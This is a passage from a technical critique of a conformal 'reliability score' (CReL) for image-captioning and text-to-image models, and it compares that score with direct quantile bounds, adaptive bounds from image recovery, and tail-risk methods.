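The calibration data adds an error that does not average out, because every test photograph shares the same margin γ. With 2,025 calibration pairs, the coverage varies by about 0.0067 between calibration samples. For the 50-dimensional Gaussian cloud, this changes the radius of 7.95 by about 0.03. If CLIP-SIM falls steadily from 0.25 at the centre to 0 at the edge, the floor changes by almost 0.001. This change is small compared to BLIP-base's lead but larger than the 0.0006 difference between Kandinsky-2.2 and FLUX.1-dev.

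Some rankings by mean are just as uncertain. SD3-M and SD3.5-L differ by 0.0006 in mean CLIP-SIM. If the values for images vary as much as those for captions in the examples, which have a standard deviation of about 0.03, the standard error of each mean is about 0.0007. The top three means are within 0.0013 of each other, so a change from third place to first is less surprising.

#### Retraining the auxiliary networks

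The largest source of uncertainty is probably the training of the autoencoder and quantile network. Each target model has its own pair of networks, trained from random starting weights on random batches, so another run would give a different region for every photograph. Averaging over test photographs would not remove this error, because the same networks produce every region.

For these tasks, Gao and colleagues report repeated runs only for different random starts of the search. With the region fixed, the search gives nearly the same average each time, but these runs don't measure how much the region itself would change. A difference of 0.01 between models could persist or disappear after retraining.

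The evaluator could repeat the scoring five times, drawing new calibration data each time, and report how often each model comes first. Eight target models with two metrics each require 16 autoencoders, and training one takes about 15 minutes. Training all 16 five times would take only around 20 hours on one graphics card, plus the time for the quantile networks and searches.

Even if the ranking is stable, it may reflect caption length rather than reliability. In the eight CLIP-SIM examples, captions average 8.0 words for BLIP-base, 8.4 for GIT-base, 10.3 for GIT-large and 12.3 for BLIP-large, which is also the order of the worst-case CLIP-SIM scores from best to worst. Short captions contain fewer details for the auxiliary networks to predict, so their prediction sets may be smaller. With only four models, the two orders have a 1 in 24 chance of matching by accident, and the order under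 BERT-SIM is different. An evaluator should still check whether caption length explains the ranking.

#### The low BERT-SIM floor of BLIP-large

BLIP-large has the lowest average BERT-SIM floor, at 0.5631. This is 0.07 below the next model, a much larger difference than any of the others. BLIP-large also has the lowest mean BERT-SIM.

Six of the 16 BLIP-large captions in the published examples contain the nonsense word "arafed" or "araffe", as in "arafed man in suit and tie". In the eight BERT-SIM examples, seven of the model's floors are between 0.61 and 0.68. The eighth is 0.4404, for a photograph of a black bear captioned "araffe in the woods at night with a stick in its mouth". The overall average is 0.5631, so many more floors in the test set must be well below 0.61.

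This may be a real weakness that is clearer in the worst case than in the mean. The gap between BLIP-base and BLIP-large is 0.024 in the means and 0.070 in the floors. The bear caption has a BERT-SIM of 0.9104, so the nonsense word barely lowers the score. The word could instead make the embeddings harder to predict and enlarge the prediction sets. An evaluator could test this by deleting the word from all captions and repeating the procedure.

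#### A test with a known answer

A stronger check would use a model with known defects. For example, an evaluator could replace a random 20% of BLIP-base's captions with captions of other photographs. The altered model would clearly be less reliable, and at α = 0.1 the floor has to account for at least half of the replacements. If CReL's score fell by much more than the variation between training runs, that would show CReL can detect such failures. If the score hardly changed, the small differences between the eight models would be hard to interpret.

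### Reading the score as a verdict on one caption

Gao and colleagues use individual examples to argue that CReL identifies errors which the ordinary metric misses. Their first example is the photograph of the baby with the toy:

| Model | Caption | CLIP-SIM | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-base | a baby in a car seat | 0.1920 (4) | −0.0202 (2) |
| BLIP-large | there is a baby […] with a toy in his mouth | 0.2306 (2) | −0.0039 (1) |
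| GIT-base | my son in his high chair | 0.2529 (1) | −0.0443 (4) |
| GIT-large | sitting in a chair with a red toy | 0.2213 (3) | −0.0435 (3) |

BLIP-large gives the best description and has the highest worst-case score. GIT-base omits the toy, and its rank drops from first to last. Gao and colleagues conclude that the reliability score ranks the captions more accurately.

A model's worst-case score for a photograph does not depend on the caption shown in the table. The quantile network predicts a region from the photograph alone, calibration on other photographs sets the margin, and the score is the lowest CLIP-SIM that a search finds in that region. If BLIP-large had generated "a cat" instead, its worst-case score for the photograph would still be −0.0039. With BERT-SIM, the score also depends on the human caption, which serves as a reference, but still not on the generated caption.

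The score can only agree with a caption's quality indirectly. If a model has trouble with a photograph, its captions for similar photographs may tend to be both varied and incorrect, which would lower the score. This is plausible, but a few examples cannot show how often it happens.

#### Examples that fit

Several examples in the appendix support the paper's interpretation. For an image of a woman with a laptop, GIT-large has the highest CLIP-SIM score, although its caption describes "a young man". The two models with the highest worst-case scores correctly mention a woman using a laptop. For an image of a double-decker bus, only GIT-large mentions the second deck, and it ranks last under CLIP-SIM but first under the worst-case score.

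Another photograph shows a little girl looking at a teddy bear. GIT-base, whose caption describes a boy, has the second-highest CLIP-SIM but the lowest worst-case score, −0.0280. The two BLIP models, whose captions mention a girl, have the highest worst-case scores.

#### Examples that do not fit

In the baby example, "a baby in a car seat" ranks second, ahead of a caption that mentions the red toy. The results are also mixed for a photograph of a horse among flowers. GIT-large is the only model to mention the horse, but it ranks first under both CLIP-SIM and the reliability score, so using the worst case doesn't change the top choice. BLIP-base, which mentions only the flowers, rises from fourth under CLIP-SIM to second under the reliability score, ahead of two models that describe a dog. Someone who thinks naming the wrong animal is worse than omitting the horse may agree with that order.

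All four models get the setting wrong for an image of a man in a suit standing in the desert. BLIP-base writes that he is "standing in a field" and scores −0.0032, while GIT-large puts him on the beach and scores 0.0386. This 0.0418 difference is almost three times the overall gap between the best and worst captioning models, although neither caption is clearly better.

The example with three cell phones on a wooden table is also weaker than Gao and colleagues suggest. GIT-large's caption is "three cell phones sitting on a table", although they write that it fails to specify the number of phones. GIT-base's caption includes both the number and the wooden table, and it already ranks first by ordinary BERT-SIM, at 0.9880.

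Gao and colleagues do not describe how they selected their examples, and a few good matches would be easy to find even if the score were unrelated to the captions. With four models, the one with the best caption would have the highest score by chance for about a quarter of the photographs, or around 500 of the 2,025 test cases.

#### Pictures and fine details

The examples for image generators have the same problem. For the prompt "A small bedroom with sofa at the end of the bed", only FLUX.1-dev places the sofa correctly. Its picture has a lower CLIP-SIM than the incorrect ones, but the model has the highest worst-case score. Another run might put the sofa beside the window, and the model's score for the prompt would not change. FLUX.1-dev also has the highest worst-case score for a prompt about people looking through a clock tower window, but its average worst-case CLIP-SIM across the test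 set is the lowest of the four generators.

Many of these examples depend on small details, which CLIP-SIM measures poorly. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that an image's similarity to its caption stays high when the caption's words are shuffled. *RoCOCO* (2023) tested matching with altered MS-COCO captions, and the retrieval accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 56.0% to between 41.4% and 46.5%, depending on the alteration. The reliability score is a minimum of CLIP-SIM, so a set in which every bedroom has its sofa in the wrong place could still have a high score.

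Gao and colleagues report no human judgements, which would help to settle what the scores mean. Asking people to rank the displayed captions would test only the indirect connection between a caption and its photograph's floor. For a direct test, an evaluator could draw 20 captions from each model for each of 200 randomly chosen photographs and ask people to rate them without knowing which model produced them. If the scores work as intended, photographs with lower floors should have more badly wrong captions among the 20.

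## Bounding the metric without a set of outputs

An evaluator who only wants a floor under the metric can skip the prediction set and calibrate the metric values themselves. To get this direct bound, the evaluator runs the target model on $n$ calibration inputs, computes ρ for each output, sorts the values and takes the $k$-th smallest, where

$$k=\lfloor (n+1)\alpha\rfloor .$$

For α = 0.1 and the 2,025 pairs that Gao and colleagues set aside for calibration, $k$ is ⌊202.6⌋ = 202, where the brackets mean "round down". The 202nd smallest value is the floor for the next output. As with the nineteen photographs, the next value is equally likely to take any of the 2,026 places in the ranking, and at most 202 of those are below the floor. The floor therefore holds with probability at least 1 − 202/2,026 = 0.9003.

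The only assumption is exchangeability. The method has no autoencoder whose reconstructions could be wrong and no search that could stop too early.

This floor would probably be much higher than CReL's. BLIP-base has a mean CLIP-SIM of 0.2330, and the captions in the published examples have a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the values are roughly normal, their 10% quantile is

$$0.233-1.28\times 0.03\approx 0.195 .$$

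By Cantelli's inequality, any distribution with this mean and standard deviation has a 10% quantile of at least 0.233 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.143. CReL's average floor for the same model is 0.007. The examples were not a random sample, so the true standard deviation may be larger, but it would have to reach 0.075 before this bound fell to CReL's floor.

The direct bound also needs fewer references. With BERT-SIM, CReL needs a human caption for every new photograph, while the direct bound needs captions only for the calibration photographs. It can therefore bound the metric from below for a photograph that nobody has captioned.

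It gives every input the same floor, which is lower than necessary for easy prompts and fails more often on hard ones.

### A floor that adapts to the input

Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025), in *Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems*, developed an adaptive version for image recovery. A recovery method turns incomplete or noisy measurements into a picture, and the metric compares this picture with the true image, which is unknown in practice. Their method estimates how the metric might turn out by generating plausible true images:

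1. Recover a picture from the measurements.
2. Draw $c$ plausible true images from a posterior sampler, a generative model that produces images consistent with the measurements.
3. Compute the metric between the recovered picture and each of these images. The α-quantile of the $c$ values is a first guess $\hat q$ at the floor.
4. Repeat this for the calibration examples, where the true image is available, and record how far each guess exceeds the actual metric value. The $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of these differences is the correction λ.
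5. For a new picture, use $\hat q-\lambda$ as the floor.

For metrics where lower is better, the signs are reversed and the result is an upper bound. The posterior sampler is approximate, so the guesses may be systematically too high or too low. The correction compensates for this on average, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − α however poor the sampler is.

In another version, a small model trained with the pinball loss predicts the quantile from the $c$ values. Wen and colleagues expected a more accurate prediction to give a tighter bound after calibration.

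#### Denoising faces

Wen and colleagues added heavy noise to 4,000 photographs of faces and restored them with a diffusion model. They used 1,000 photographs to train the quantile predictor and repeatedly split the other 3,000 at random, with 70% for calibration and 30% for testing. Of the four metrics they used, PSNR measures pixel errors, SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS and DISTS compare features from neural networks.

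With α = 0.05 and 32 samples per photograph, all three bounds had an average coverage between 95.00% and 95.03% on every metric over 10,000 random splits. The constant bound was the loosest, and the two adaptive bounds followed the actual quality of each picture much more closely. The trained predictor was hardly better than the simple sample quantile, and more elaborate predictors did not help either.

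The number of samples also made little difference. This matters because each sample took about 2.7 seconds, so drawing 32 in sequence would take almost a minute and a half per photograph.

#### Shorter MRI scans

An MRI scanner can work faster by collecting only part of the usual measurements. At an acceleration of 8, it collects an eighth of them. Wen and colleagues simulated a knee scan that starts at an acceleration of 16 and collects more data, at accelerations of 8, 4, 2 and 1, until the bound on image quality is good enough. They used DISTS because an earlier clinical study had found that, of 35 metrics, it agreed best with radiologists' ratings. They repeated the simulation with PSNR.

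| Stopping rule | Bound | Average acceleration | Coverage among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISTS at most 0.16 | Constant | 2.000 | 0.9504 |
| DISTS at most 0.16 | Sample quantile | 3.973 | 0.9323 |
| PSNR at least 33 dB | Constant | 2.000 | 0.9503 |
| PSNR at least 33 dB | Sample quantile | 4.048 | 0.9514 |

The constant bound is the same for every image, so every scan has to continue to an acceleration of 2. With the adaptive bound on DISTS, more than 80% of the scans could stop at an acceleration of 4 or higher. The size of this advantage depends on the thresholds, which Wen and colleagues set at levels where the constant bound requires an acceleration of 2.

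The bound covers 95% of all images at each acceleration, but in one case it covered only 93.2% of the accepted images. The scan stops when the bound looks good, which favours images for which the bound is too optimistic. Wen and colleagues consider 93.2% very close to the target, but the 6.8% miss rate is over a third higher than the permitted 5%. Coverage could fall in the same way when someone rewrites a prompt until its floor is high enough.

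Wen and colleagues also calibrated the bound on images from the centre of the knee and tested it on images progressively closer to the edge. Coverage fell slightly for LPIPS, dropped below the target for PSNR only near the edge, and stayed above the target throughout for DISTS and SSIM. These results are encouraging, but a modest change of position within the same type of scan is a mild test of exchangeability.

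### Floors for text-to-image models

In image recovery, the picture is known but the true image is not. The problem is easier for a text-to-image model, where the unknown is the next picture generated from a known prompt, because the evaluator can draw samples from the target model itself instead of an approximate posterior sampler.

Suppose an evaluator generates several pictures for each of nine calibration prompts and takes the 20% quantile of their CLIP-SIM values as the guess. One further picture per prompt gives the actual value. The guesses exceed the actual values by these amounts:

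−0.05, −0.04, −0.03, −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, 0.00, 0.01, 0.04.

For α = 0.2, the correction is the ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8th smallest difference, 0.01. If the guess for the prompt about three cell phones is 0.22, the floor for that prompt is 0.22 − 0.01 = 0.21.

With enough samples, calibration is unnecessary, because the ranking argument also works within a single prompt. For example, after 19 pictures have been generated from a prompt, the next one has at least a 90% chance of scoring no lower than the second lowest of them. The impossibility result of Barber and colleagues does not rule this out, because it concerns inputs for which the data contain no second output, and an evaluator of a generative model can produce as many outputs for the same input as necessary.

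Setting a floor from nineteen pictures for each of 2,025 prompts, and checking it against a twentieth, would take 40,500 pictures. Gao and colleagues generated 40,504 for each model but used 90% of them to train the auxiliary networks. As with the nineteen photographs, the actual coverage of such a floor would be below 80% in about 8% of cases.

Calibration is useful when sampling takes a lot of compute. The lowest score among four pictures is a lower bound that holds for another picture from the same prompt with only 80% probability. A correction calibrated on other prompts can raise this coverage to 90% on average.

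DINO-SIM is closer to the problem Wen and colleagues address, because a new prompt has no real photograph. An evaluator could compare the generated picture with others from the same prompt, using them as stand-ins for the photograph, and calibrate the resulting estimate on prompts that do have photographs. But if a model makes the same mistake in every picture, the pictures will resemble each other closely and the estimate will be too high. Calibration would correct for this only on average across prompts.

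If there is only one output per input, a network can predict the α-quantile of the metric directly from the input, and the same conformal correction is then applied. This network estimates a single number, whereas CReL's quantile network has to estimate thresholds for 2,048 directions in a 50-dimensional space. The direct bound also degrades less if the network learns nothing from the photograph. The network then predicts the same number for every photograph, which gives the constant direct bound, and for BLIP-base that would be about 0.195. If CReL's network learns nothing from the photograph, its region has to cover the captions of all photographs, and the worst of those captions determines the score.

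### Averages over the worst outputs

A quantile does not indicate how bad the outputs below it are. The two invented captioning models from the first section illustrate the problem, because one of them scores 0.02 on a twentieth of the photographs:

| Model | Mean | 10% quantile | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sometimes writes nonsense | 0.258 | 0.27 | 0.145 |

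At α = 0.1, the direct bound ranks the wrong model first, because the nonsense makes up only 5% of its captions. Setting α to 0.03 would lower that model's floor to 0.02, but only an evaluator who already suspected rare failures would think of doing so. The average of the worst 10% detects them without this knowledge. In finance it is known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). If $q_p$ is the $p$-quantile of the metric, it equals

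$$\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha q_p\,dp .$$

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) describes how to bound this average and any other weighted average of quantiles. The paper uses losses, where higher is worse, so for a similarity metric the loss could be 1 − ρ.

1. Sort the $n$ calibration losses. For continuous losses, the share of the population with a loss of at most the $i$-th smallest follows a Beta distribution with parameters $i$ and $n-i+1$, whatever the loss distribution is.
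2. Use this fact to find lower limits $b_1,\dots,b_n$ for these shares that all hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Construct the worst loss distribution compatible with the limits. Any probability left over above the largest observed loss goes to the highest loss that is possible at all.
4. Calculate the tail average of this distribution, which is an upper bound on the true one.

The leftover probability in step 3 can ruin the bound. A simple choice of limits, based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, lowers every observed share by the same margin, $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. For 2,025 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.027. Since a cosine can be as low as −1, the method has to assume that 2.7% of captions score −1, and these make up 27% of the worst tenth. For the steady model, the guaranteed tail average would be

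$$0.27\times(-1)+0.73\times 0.25\approx -0.09 ,$$

although every caption scores 0.25.

Snell and colleagues therefore prefer limits based on the Berk–Jones statistic. These are tighter at the extremes, where the Beta distributions are narrower. For tail averages, they also drop the limits on smaller losses that do not affect the result.

An object-detection experiment on MS-COCO bounded the average loss of the worst 10% of images, with 95% confidence, for a chosen detection threshold. The bound was 0.419 with the adapted Berk–Jones limits, 0.454 with a method based on single order statistics, and 0.971 with limits that use a uniform margin. The maximum possible loss is 1. With the threshold chosen using the adapted limits, the average loss of the worst 10% of test images was 0.207, about half the bound. Part of the gap comes from a correction for comparing many possible thresholds. *Occupancy-based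 Quantile Risk Control* (2026) notes that a confidence limit on the whole loss distribution often overestimates the risk.

For a single quantile, the simple order statistic gave a better guarantee than Berk–Jones (0.166 against 0.179). But the Berk–Jones limits cover all quantiles simultaneously, so an evaluator can choose the risk measure after seeing the data.

Like the guarantee of Conformal Language Modeling, these bounds hold with probability 1 − δ over calibration samples. They also require independent examples from one distribution. An evaluator who uses a single order statistic can meet the same standard by choosing a slightly lower value. With 2,025 values, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it would be about the 180th smallest instead of the 202nd. To compare eight models this way, the evaluator would divide δ by eight so that all the floors hold simultaneously.

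### When a set gives the same floor

As in Simeone's result, every direct bound $q(x)$ has a matching prediction set:

$$C(x)=\{\hat y:\rho(\hat y,\text{ref})\ge q(x)\}.$$

Its worst case is no lower than $q(x)$, and no valid set can give a higher floor than the best direct bound.

Kiyani and colleagues prove a more general version for someone who has to choose an action without knowing the outcome. For each input $x$, this person wants an action $a(x)$ and a utility certificate $\nu(x)$, which is a floor on the utility, chosen to make the average certificate as high as possible. The person can optimize the action and certificate directly, or find the best prediction set and then take the action with the highest worst-case utility over that set. Kiyani and colleagues show that both approaches achieve the same average certificate.

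This follows from the construction above. The set of all outcomes for which the best action's utility is at least its certificate $\nu(x)$ has the required coverage, and the action's worst-case utility over that set is at least $\nu(x)$. A decision maker restricted to prediction sets can therefore do as well as an unrestricted one, as long as the sets are built from the utility. The theorem does not extend to sets built in another way, such as CReL's region.

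With several actions, a set does more than supply a number. In one experiment, Kiyani and colleagues used chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four possible actions. Part of their utility table reads:

| Diagnosis | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |

If the prediction set contains pneumonia and COVID-19, the worst-case utilities of the four actions are 0, 3, 3 and 7, so the rule's choice is to order more tests, with a certified utility of 7. If the set also contains "normal", ordering more tests is still the best choice, but the certified utility drops to 4.

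A rule that maximized expected utility took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. With sets designed for this utility table and α = 0.02, that share fell below 10%, and average utility dropped by less than 5%. In a second experiment, on film recommendations, the method made 75% fewer recommendations of films that users rated 1 or 2, but average utility was 15% lower.

The reliability score involves no such choice. The model produces its caption regardless, so only the certificate is left to calculate, and calculating it directly is simpler.

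### Several metrics and a worst example

A prediction set does have an advantage when several metrics matter. Whenever the set contains the output, the floors for all metrics hold at once:

$$P\Big(\rho_j(\hat Y)\ge \min_{\hat y\in C(X)}\rho_j(\hat y)\ \text{ for every } j\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

Separate direct bounds at the 90% level may all hold together less than 90% of the time. With two metrics, the output could fall below one floor in 10% of cases and below the other in a different 10%, so both floors might hold only 80% of the time. The simplest remedy is to allow each metric a 5% miss rate by using the 101st smallest of 2,025 values instead of the 202nd. A less conservative method is to express each output's shortfall in standard deviations below that metric's mean, take the largest shortfall across the metrics and calibrate that single number. The means and standard deviations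 would have to come from separate data.

A prediction set also protects against choosing a metric after the fact. Suppose a developer tries a hundred metrics on the calibration data and publishes the one with the most favorable direct bound. The 90% guarantee no longer applies to that bound, because the developer used the same data to select it. With a single valid prediction set, the guarantee covers all hundred metrics at once.

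CReL hardly benefits from this advantage in practice, because each autoencoder is specific to one metric. For the image generators, the embeddings also differ between metrics, and a region of CLIP embeddings cannot give a floor for DINO-SIM. The published floors for each image generator therefore come from two different sets, and even if both sets are valid, the guaranteed probability that both floors hold together is only 80%. Gao and colleagues say that training is needed once per target model, but the method as they define it requires a new autoencoder for each metric.

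A single latent region for CLIP embeddings could be used for every metric that depends only on those embeddings, such as a caption's similarity to its photograph or to a human caption. To include DINO-SIM as well, the autoencoder would have to encode CLIP and DINO embeddings together.

A prediction set can in principle also supply a worst example, but CReL returns only an embedding. With the direct bound, an evaluator can examine actual captions or pictures that the target model produced. Without ties, 201 of the 2,025 calibration outputs score below the floor. They belong to other inputs, but the evaluator can still sort the failures by type. If the evaluator generates 19 outputs for a single prompt, the lowest-scoring one is an example of what can go wrong with that prompt.
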